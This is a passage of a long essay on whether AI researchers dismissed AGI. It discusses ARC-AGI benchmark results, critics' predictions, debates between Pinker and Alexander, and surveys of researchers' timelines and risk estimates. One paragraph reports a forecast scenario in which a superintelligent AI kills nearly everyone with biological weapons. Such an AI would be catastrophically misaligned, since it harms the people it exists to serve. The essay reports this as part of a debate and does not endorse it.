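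AI researchers have given this criticism a hearing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, describes Koch and Peterson's argument at some length. ICML published a paper in which Iranmanesh and others (2026) accept that benchmarking was no mistake but ask what the field loses by concentrating on it. According to AIhub's list, the 17 chapters of the AAAI's 2025 report include one on "Diversity of AI Research Approaches", along with chapters on subjects such as reasoning and hardware. That spring, a task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body that promotes computing research, held round tables where AAAI Fellows and others proposed new directions. The task force drew on these for the CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025).

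Another chapter of the AAAI report presents an alternative from within the mainstream. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who led the chapter on embodied AI, writes that text leaves out everyday knowledge people take for granted, and that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act. Three-quarters of those who answered the survey questions on embodiment called it important to the future of AI research. But only about a third of all respondents answered those questions, and they had chosen the topic, so they were probably keener on it than most. Mackworth questions these ways of training AI without dismissing the goal of general intelligence, since he sees no intrinsic obstacle to embodied machines that match people.

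In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented the result as a rebuke to the industry. The result also makes it hard to portray doubt about LLMs as heresy, since most of these researchers shared it, even though most of the money backs the other side.

Defenders of that spending say that resources went to the methods that had produced results. Neural networks had been out of favour for years before AlexNet won, and researchers switched to them because they performed well. LLMs then improved at one task after another as developers made them larger, which no rival method had done. A laboratory that moved half its computers to program search in 2022, they argue, would have given up reliable improvement for a method that might not have worked.

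But results also depend on resources, and we can't tell how well a method would do with a large budget if it has never had one. Case and Danger report a small test of this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They wrote a puzzle-solving program with no neural network, and it solved 13% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test that Chollet's foundation released in 2025. The third-placed team in the 2025 contest scored about the same on the hidden puzzles, at more than five thousand times the cost. When Case and Danger combined their program with the previous year's winning neural system, the combination scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. Two people with very little money had evidently found something that the big laboratories had overlooked. But they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI, and by the end of 2026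 their combined score was far behind the leaders'.

### The critics' predictions in 2026

Chollet's claims are the easiest to check because he designed tests for them. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams competed and the best scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The paper concluded that the reasoning of leading models still depended on how much relevant knowledge they had. The ARC Prize website said that AGI remained unsolved and that "new ideas" were still needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

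ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was meant to be harder. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. That spring the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July the best official score was 7.8%. In September ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%, and at 99.9% with a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the game and stores its notes. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

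Constantin (2026) objects in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the near-perfect score depended on the harness. This is true, but the harness doesn't supply the rules of the games. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes down, while the other one also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, as a person's memory would. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the low scores came partly from models losing their earlier reasoning. Astra also scored eight times as much as its predecessor on the standard harness, so the other harness can't explain that improvement.

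Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He had built a test in advance, let his opponents take it, and changed his mind when they did well, which is how an open-minded critic should behave.

It also makes two of his earlier claims look doubtful. He had told Koch and Peterson that the field had been getting diminishing returns for years, and guessed that training runs costing billions of dollars might make models 20% better. Models have since improved far more than that on his own test, though this came from better training methods as well as larger models. He had also said that OpenAI set AGI back by five to ten years, which would make it odd that progress then exceeded his expectations. He could still say that progress would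 have been faster without OpenAI, but nobody can check that.

Chollet's positive proposal has done better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an LLM write, test and revise small programs that might explain a puzzle. It scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), LLMs wrote out each game's rules as a program and checked it against what happened. Both methods are close to the program search Chollet wanted, with an LLM guiding it. Apparently he was right that this kind of search was missing, but LLMs were closer to supplying it than he thought.

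Marcus claims vindication more loudly. Astra solved the games by writing compact rules in a shorthand it invented and planning with them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, "often to exceptional hostility". But most people took him to be saying that engineers would have to add symbolic machinery to neural networks. If a model that learns to write its own symbols also counts, it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. His 2023 remark that AI couldn't cope with new things was clearer, and Astra's performance in unfamiliar games is strong evidence against applying it to today's models. He replies that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, which is a fair and testable prediction.

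In his boldest technical argument, made in 2023, LeCun assumed that each token (a word or part of a word) an LLM produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about one chance in 22,000 of being right. He concluded that no one could fix this without a major redesign.

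The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Models now check their work and backtrack. The length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time has been doubling every three to four months since 2024, according to METR figures that the philosopher Dan Williams cites in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). If LeCun's assumption held, models should have had almost no chance of completing long tasks. His argument about the physical world holds up better. Success at proofs and puzzle games is weak evidence against it, since he expects LLMs to do well where sequences are predictable.

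Sutton's complaint that LLMs don't learn on the job is still partly true. Frieder's system doesn't train its model on the ARC-AGI-3 games it is tested on. It keeps files of rules it has confirmed and guesses it has ruled out, and consults them later. Sutton might not call that learning, but it serves some of the same purposes. Developers have also taken up reinforcement learning, his speciality, and for each test, one of Frieder's selected entries used it.

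So the LLM developers did adopt some of their critics' ideas, namely program search, explicit rules and learning from rewards, once they could add them to an LLM. The complaint about a monoculture is strongest for ideas that would replace the LLM altogether. Those are much harder to get adopted, and the success of the additions doesn't tell us whether they would work.

### The charge against the sceptics

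Williams describes himself as a sceptic, but he also criticises other sceptics. He doubts what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", whose supporters expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any human soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly. He doubts it partly because events on that scale rarely happen and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he wants sceptics to be "responsible" and acknowledge how fast AI has improved. In his view, they shouldn't call it fancy autocomplete, deny that it can do things it already does, or confidently announce that deep learning is about to hit a wall (an allusion to a 2022 essay by Marcus).

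Williams's evidence is mostly about capabilities. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was helping to develop them. Williams also compares forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. By contrast, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in 2021 for the years to 2026, and it has held up surprisingly well.

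One missed forecast and one good one don't prove much, especially since people remember Kokotajlo's scenario because it turned out well. The forecasters in the tournament were also not AI researchers. But the 2.3% forecast missed badly enough to suggest that cautious people with good records were systematically too cautious about AI.

Williams's main point holds even if his examples are selective. The best sceptical arguments, he says, concern speed and scale. They may show that AI will improve more slowly, or change the economy more gradually, than enthusiasts expect, but not that it is heading somewhere else. None of them is conclusive, so sceptics have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right, and governments should take that possibility into account. Anyone who rejects all of this has to explain why the trends will stop, but a sceptic could accept it and still bet against AGI by 2030.

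Williams counts Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, among the responsible sceptics. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has a much lower opinion of Pinker's record. In autumn 2026, after some of Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined in an open letter that set out his arguments, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

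Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is also limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

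Alexander answers that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", not anything so philosophical. In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good reason to think it will do so just below human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found something similar in rats and other animals, and AI models that translate better also write better sonnets.

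He then goes through Pinker's record. In a 2022 exchange, Marcus pointed out that early models couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker noted that a model couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Larger models stopped making these mistakes, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

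Alexander is clearly right about the track record. Someone who repeatedly expects progress to stall, and is repeatedly wrong, ought to say what he has learned. But Alexander's answer doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. A machine could be cleverer than any biologist and still have to wait months to see whether a drug works. ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to both men. Astra had to experiment to learn the rules of each game, as Pinker would expect, but it needed fewer experiments than most people. Clinical trials, however, take far more time and money than moves in a game.

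In his long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker quotes the passage of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligent machine kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and that the forecast's writers called 2027 their single most likely year when they published it. That year was about six weeks away when Pinker wrote. He acknowledges that their median dates were later. If nothing of the kind happens in 2027, that will count against their timing but not much against the rest of their case.

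The two men were partly arguing about different things. Alexander's best evidence shows that Pinker underestimated what AI would be able to do. Pinker's main concern is whether capable AI would kill us, and he could be right about that even if he was badly wrong about AI's abilities. They engaged with each other's arguments, writing thousands of words in reply, which is more than the 2009 AAAI panel did for the people whose fears it was judging.

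Williams, Pinker and Alexander are not AI researchers. Williams's and Pinker's views can show how some educated people outside the field think about AGI, but even if Alexander is right that Pinker is stubborn, that is not evidence that mainstream AI researchers are closed-minded.

### "The AGI Inquisition"

Some sceptics say they are the ones under attack. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, writes that online abuse of AI critics, particularly women, grew worse around the release of Astra. He names Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, and the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij. In his view, enthusiasts treat a simple request for evidence as a lack of faith and punish it.

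Abuse of this kind is wrong whatever the evidence on AGI, and it could well make a younger researcher keep quiet. Monroe offers less support for his claim that companies "surely" organised part of it. He also gives little sign of what would change his mind, since he calls AGI a marketing term and predicts that the AI age "will end, one way or another". Marcus complains more specifically that enthusiasts got to try Astra before its release and sceptics didn't. OpenAI can choose its testers, but if he is right, the first public verdicts came from people inclined to like the model.

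The sceptics are sometimes harsh too. LeCun called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), which is the kind of thing people used to say about Legg.

### Who has the money and the posts

Critics of LLMs now blame sponsors' preference for measurable progress, as the AGI community did earlier in its criticism of narrow AI.

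But today's critics are far more powerful than the AGI community was. LeCun and Sutton have Turing Awards. In June 2026, LeCun was raising $1 billion for his own approach while warning that the AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). OpenAI publishes research on how its models perform on Chollet's test. These critics are being heard, but they lack a comparable share of computing power. The $1 billion LeCun was seeking is a hundredth of what OpenAI and Nvidia said they might spend together.

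The charge against the sceptics reverses the old positions more completely. In 2006 the people who believed in AGI needed grants and referees' approval from people who didn't. Now believers run some of the world's richest companies, and a professor who thinks they are fooling themselves can't stop them from training a model. If the professor is wrong, the likely harm is that the public and governments prepare too late, whereas companies that are wrong can commit most of the field's resources to their mistake.

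Koch and Peterson found that universities increasingly depend on companies for grants, data and computing power, which makes them less of a counterweight than they were. The Apple scientist who told them why companies prefer scaling to new ideas asked not to be named. That request may mean little, since many companies restrict what employees can say to outsiders, but it may also mean that doubting the LLM route has become awkward inside a company, much as mentioning AGI once was in a university department.

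## What AI researchers believe and whether evidence moves them

Anonymous surveys are the best evidence of what AI researchers privately think about AGI. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series. It surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016 (352 replies) and 2022 (738 replies), and in six leading conferences and journals in 2023 (2,778 replies).

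The survey's main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is harder to achieve than AGI as most people use the term, because "every task" includes physical work such as rewiring a house. Respondents in 2023 were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance that such machines would be feasible by 2047.

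Each person gave three dates with a probability for each. To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's responses and averaged the curves, entering "never" as 100 million years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging both require judgement, so the 2047 estimate partly depends on how the team did the calculation.

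### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and this group gave far later dates.

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 10% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
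| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

It is hard to see why machines that could do every task by 2047 would need another 69 years to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest some possibilities. People who got the occupations question had to think first about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. These concrete examples may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, although they were instructed not to.

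The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents got a list of probabilities and filled in the years, and half got a list of years and filled in the probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. A journalist could therefore accurately report that AI researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything by 2040, by 2057 or by 2116, so one of those dates alone isn't enough to judge whether the field is closed-minded or open-minded.

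People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same survey answers. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked the Fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers honoured by the society, when they expected "superintelligence". He used Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of 193 Fellows, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen.

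Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that for 92.5% of the Fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he hadn't asked about threats. Russell himself, one of the most worried people in the field, had answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell pointed to another survey, of highly cited AI researchers, in which more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic.

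Counting everyone who didn't answer "never", 75% of these Fellows expected superintelligence eventually. Etzioni's total is also correct, but it is about whether superintelligence is near rather than whether it is possible. The 75% figure counts against the idea that the establishment denied AGI could exist, since most of this very senior group expected machines well beyond it. The other 20 Fellows chose "never", but a multiple-choice poll can't show whether they had good reasons.

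### Doubting a method, or the goal

In the AAAI's 2025 survey of 475 respondents, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. They could doubt this and still think AGI possible by another route, or by adding something to current methods.

When the survey asked respondents to choose between priorities, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose AGI. Someone who wants AGI very much could still choose the first option. The survey also found that 70% opposed halting work aimed at AGI until researchers could fully control such systems. This is evidence against the view that the field considers AGI research disreputable, though people may oppose a ban on research that they would never do themselves.

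The 2025 survey *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, by Bertram Højer and colleagues, gives more support to the charge of closed-mindedness. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience. Only 29% considered current language systems intelligent, and only 16.2% saw building intelligent systems as a goal of their research. The second figure fits Nilsson's complaint that researchers had given up that goal. But some respondents were linguists and neuroscientists who never had it, and a researcher can work on translation and still take AGI seriously. Respondents agreed most that intelligence requires generalising, adapting and reasoning, a list that even Pei Wang could mostly accept.

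The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, is the best recent source that asks about AGI directly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

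Headlines tend to report only the 2050. To get the overall chance of AGI by then, you have to multiply the chance that it comes at all by the chance that it comes by 2050 if it does:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

This gives about 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

These figures are rough, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members. Ann is certain that AGI will come this century, but gives only a 10% chance that it comes by 2050. Bob gives an 80% chance that it comes this century and, if it does, a 90% chance that it comes by 2050. Carol's answers to the same questions are 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 10%, 72% and 15%, so the median is 15%. Real panels are larger and probably less peculiar, but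 we would need the individual answers to know how far off the 40% is. The question was also about whether the panel would *agree* that AGI existed. People argue about what the word means, so a majority might take years to agree about a machine that already met the definition.

This also should not be called the opinion of AI researchers. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts in an earlier round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

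A result from the panel's first report was misreported as a probability. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote that the average expert saw only a 23% chance that the world would resemble the fastest of three scenarios by 2030, while industry leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* covered the same report. But the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would *choose* that scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely the scenario was. Every panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose it and still be certain that another scenario would be chosen more often. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed this out.

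### What they make of the warnings

Critics say the field refused to listen to certain arguments, and AI Impacts asked its survey respondents about some of them. One was the intelligence explosion, which the AAAI's panel had viewed with "overall skepticism" in 2009. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In 2023, respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine will give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

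About 55% of respondents to the same survey also dismissed people's concerns about future risks from AI, saying they were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Perhaps researchers thought the public was worried about the wrong things. Some might also have dismissed a worry they partly shared if it came from an outsider.

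When researchers could name their main concern about AI in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This doesn't contradict the 5%, because someone can think a disaster has a one in twenty chance of happening and still worry more about something else. But the two surveys produce opposite headlines about whether experts fear extinction.

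The panel's next wave, in May and June 2026, shows the same sensitivity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had said faster. The questions differ too much for a proper comparison, and people can want a slowdown because of jobs or energy use. Still, opinion seems to have moved, and people are less likely to ask for a halt to something they regard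 as science fiction.

### Who answers

Most people AI Impacts contacts for its surveys don't reply. In 2023, the response rate was 15% across 18,459 working email addresses. If people who care about AGI are more likely to respond, the results will make the field look more interested in it than it is.

To limit bias in who replied, Grace and colleagues paid each respondent $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the sample as a whole, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The most eminent researchers are therefore somewhat under-represented, which matters when the complaint is about an establishment. However, respondents' citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference to when they expected high-level machine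 intelligence. The respondents who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio and Bart Selman, a co-chair of the AAAI's panel.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that enthusiasts didn't dominate the survey. It also means that most of these forecasts came from people who hadn't thought very hard about the question.

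Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted. If others did the same, the survey is missing some of the firmest sceptics. But a person who won't answer a question because of who is asking it comes fairly close to refusing the other side a hearing, even if he is right about the wording.

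Other surveys have this problem more severely. AI Impacts has collected twelve that asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, with median answers from 2035 to 2074. It thinks that several over-represent people who are especially optimistic that human-level AI will arrive soon. A survey of people at an AGI conference will get different results from a survey of AAAI Fellows, even if the questions are the same.

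In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 10% of researchers thought their own date for high-level machine intelligence differed a lot from a typical colleague's, while 44% saw little disagreement and 46% a moderate amount. That is hard to reconcile with a field that treats some views on AGI as heresy. But their forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries, so many of them must have had little idea what their colleagues thought. You would expect this if people rarely discuss the subject, whether from embarrassment or because they have other things to do.

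### Whether opinions move

The 2016 and 2022 results were nearly identical, at 2061 and 2060. This doesn't prove that researchers had stopped paying attention, since forecasters who aren't surprised by anything have no reason to change their date. But those six years included GPT-3 and other large language models that could write fluent text, which few people in 2016 had expected so soon.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in late 2019, including some who had also answered in 2016. Following the same people is a much better test of whether researchers change their minds than comparing two different groups. As a group, the repeat respondents moved their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence, the year by which they thought it as likely as not to exist, from 2062 to 2076, though there were too few of them for the change to be statistically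 significant. Yet the 2019 respondents overall expected many particular achievements sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For a program that could write a New York Times bestseller, the 50% date was 2034 instead of 2059. Researchers evidently noticed that language systems were improving, but they didn't conclude that general intelligence was any nearer. Some may have had a good reason, such as believing that fluent writing has little to do with general intelligence, though they would have needed to revise that belief later.

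AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier in 2023. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next one in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Neither the larger sample nor the form of the question explains the shift. Respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, and even the group whose version of the question tended to produce later dates put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, compared with 37 for both groups combined in 2022.

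It is harder to say whether researchers were responding to evidence or to excitement, since 2023 brought plenty of both. Their answers about particular tasks help a little. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was only one year. If excitement alone had driven the answers, more of the 11 should have moved earlier too. It is odd, though, that expectations for individual tasks changed so little while the overall forecast moved by 13 years. Part of the explanation is that most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move.

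The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a cleaner comparison, because 264 experts and forecasters answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Across both groups, 74% stayed within a point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more than that. The overall shift was small but in the right direction. However, the question was about AI's impact, and someone who became convinced that AGI was near might still expect hospitals and law firms to adopt it slowly.

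### Hinton and Bengio

The two best-known changes of mind came in the same year as the jump in the survey. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or longer. He now predicted five to 20 years, without much confidence.

Geoffrey Hinton gave reasons for changing his mind that others could check. He had spent years trying to make computers learn more like brains because he assumed brains learned better. Then he noticed that a large language model held far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Many copies of a model can also learn different things at the same time and share them almost at once, which people can't do. He concluded that the machines' way of learning might be better. This is open to dispute, since a child needs far less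 text, but he argued from evidence and against the assumption behind his own work.

Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years or decades away. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from that August, he explained why he hadn't worried sooner. Researchers find it hard to accept such conclusions, he wrote, because doing so means questioning the value of their own work.

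Bengio's account is better evidence of closed-mindedness than most of what the accusers offer, because he is a leading mainstream researcher describing his own. But it concerns the dangers of AGI, which Wang and Goertzel were not complaining about. Bengio also describes avoiding the subject because it might make researchers feel guilty, while Nilsson thought they were afraid of looking foolish.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds late, but that is better than not changing them at all. Both had the standing to ignore the new systems, yet they took positions that many of their friends disliked. By his own later account, Hinton had expected general machines to take longer to arrive than he now thinks they will. He has also expected progress too soon. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's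 *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as a miss.

### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts are a stricter test of whether researchers changed their views enough, because predictions can be compared with outcomes. The results depend heavily on the kind of task.

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey were too optimistic about robots and too cautious about language. They gave a 50% chance that by about 2022 a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop worker, but machines still couldn't do this in 2023. They expected a program to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by about 2026, and ChatGPT could do that roughly three years earlier.

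They did worst on mathematics. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem by 2050, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Within about three years, AI had solved or helped to solve two of these, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) surveyed experts in August and September 2025, when they had more evidence, but they were still much too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and the most cautious quarter gave 30%. An event in 2026 doesn't refute a 60% forecast for 2040, but few people who gave that answer can have expected two of the problems to be solved within 15 months.

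Researchers seem to have misjudged their own work in the same way. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 which jobs would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common type of answer was computer and mathematical jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. That hasn't happened yet, but in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which reports that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The employees have seen the systems firsthand, though people who sign a statement about fast progress are more likely to believe in it.

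The panel's forecasts of software work should have been easier, because they covered only about eight months. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In late April 2026, the longest task that any system could complete with 80% success was about an hour and a half. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, slightly below the median forecast for the end of the year.

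It is not quite settled whether the forecast was too low. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no newer results on METR's page on 6 October. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the true figure could often be half or double the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that relatively few of the tasks are still too hard for the newest models. If the 80% figure kept doubling every four months, roughly as the 50% figure has since 2024, it would be about 12 hours by the end of December, and the experts' forecast would be less than a third of the true value.

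In their longer forecast, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. Together with the 3.4-hour median, this implies that the experts expected task length to more than double in eight months, then take at least three years to more than double again. The two medians may reflect different experts' answers, and trends do slow down, but METR's figures showed no sign of such a slowdown when the panel answered.

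### Too slow, but compared with whom

People who update their predictions properly should find AI progress slower than they expected about as often as they find it faster. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote beneath the July statement that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. If her experience is typical, researchers have been updating in the right direction but not far enough. The record on language, mathematics and software suggests the same.

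Caution about AI appears to be common outside the field too, so the field's old embarrassment about AGI does not seem to explain the experts' caution. The panel includes superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments and mostly have no reputation in AI to protect. In the spring of 2026 they gave the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100 as the experts did, and their median date was 2047, only three years earlier than the experts'. In 2025 they had expected AI to matter less than the experts did. They were bolder than the experts about software, expecting AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028. The general public's median for those tasks was 2037, later than either group's.

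Believing in AGI did not make people much better at predicting the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the forecasts of 421 volunteers, most of them with some experience in AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and they did no better than those who expected it later. The group as a whole did well on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted a best score of 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were probably as bullish about AI as anyone, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

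## Whether work on general intelligence was kept out of journals, grants and jobs

Surveys of researchers' views on AGI can't show whether editors, referees, funders and hiring committees excluded people working on it. A researcher may reject a paper that mentions AGI despite privately expecting it, or judge the paper fairly despite thinking AGI absurd.

### What mainstream outlets published

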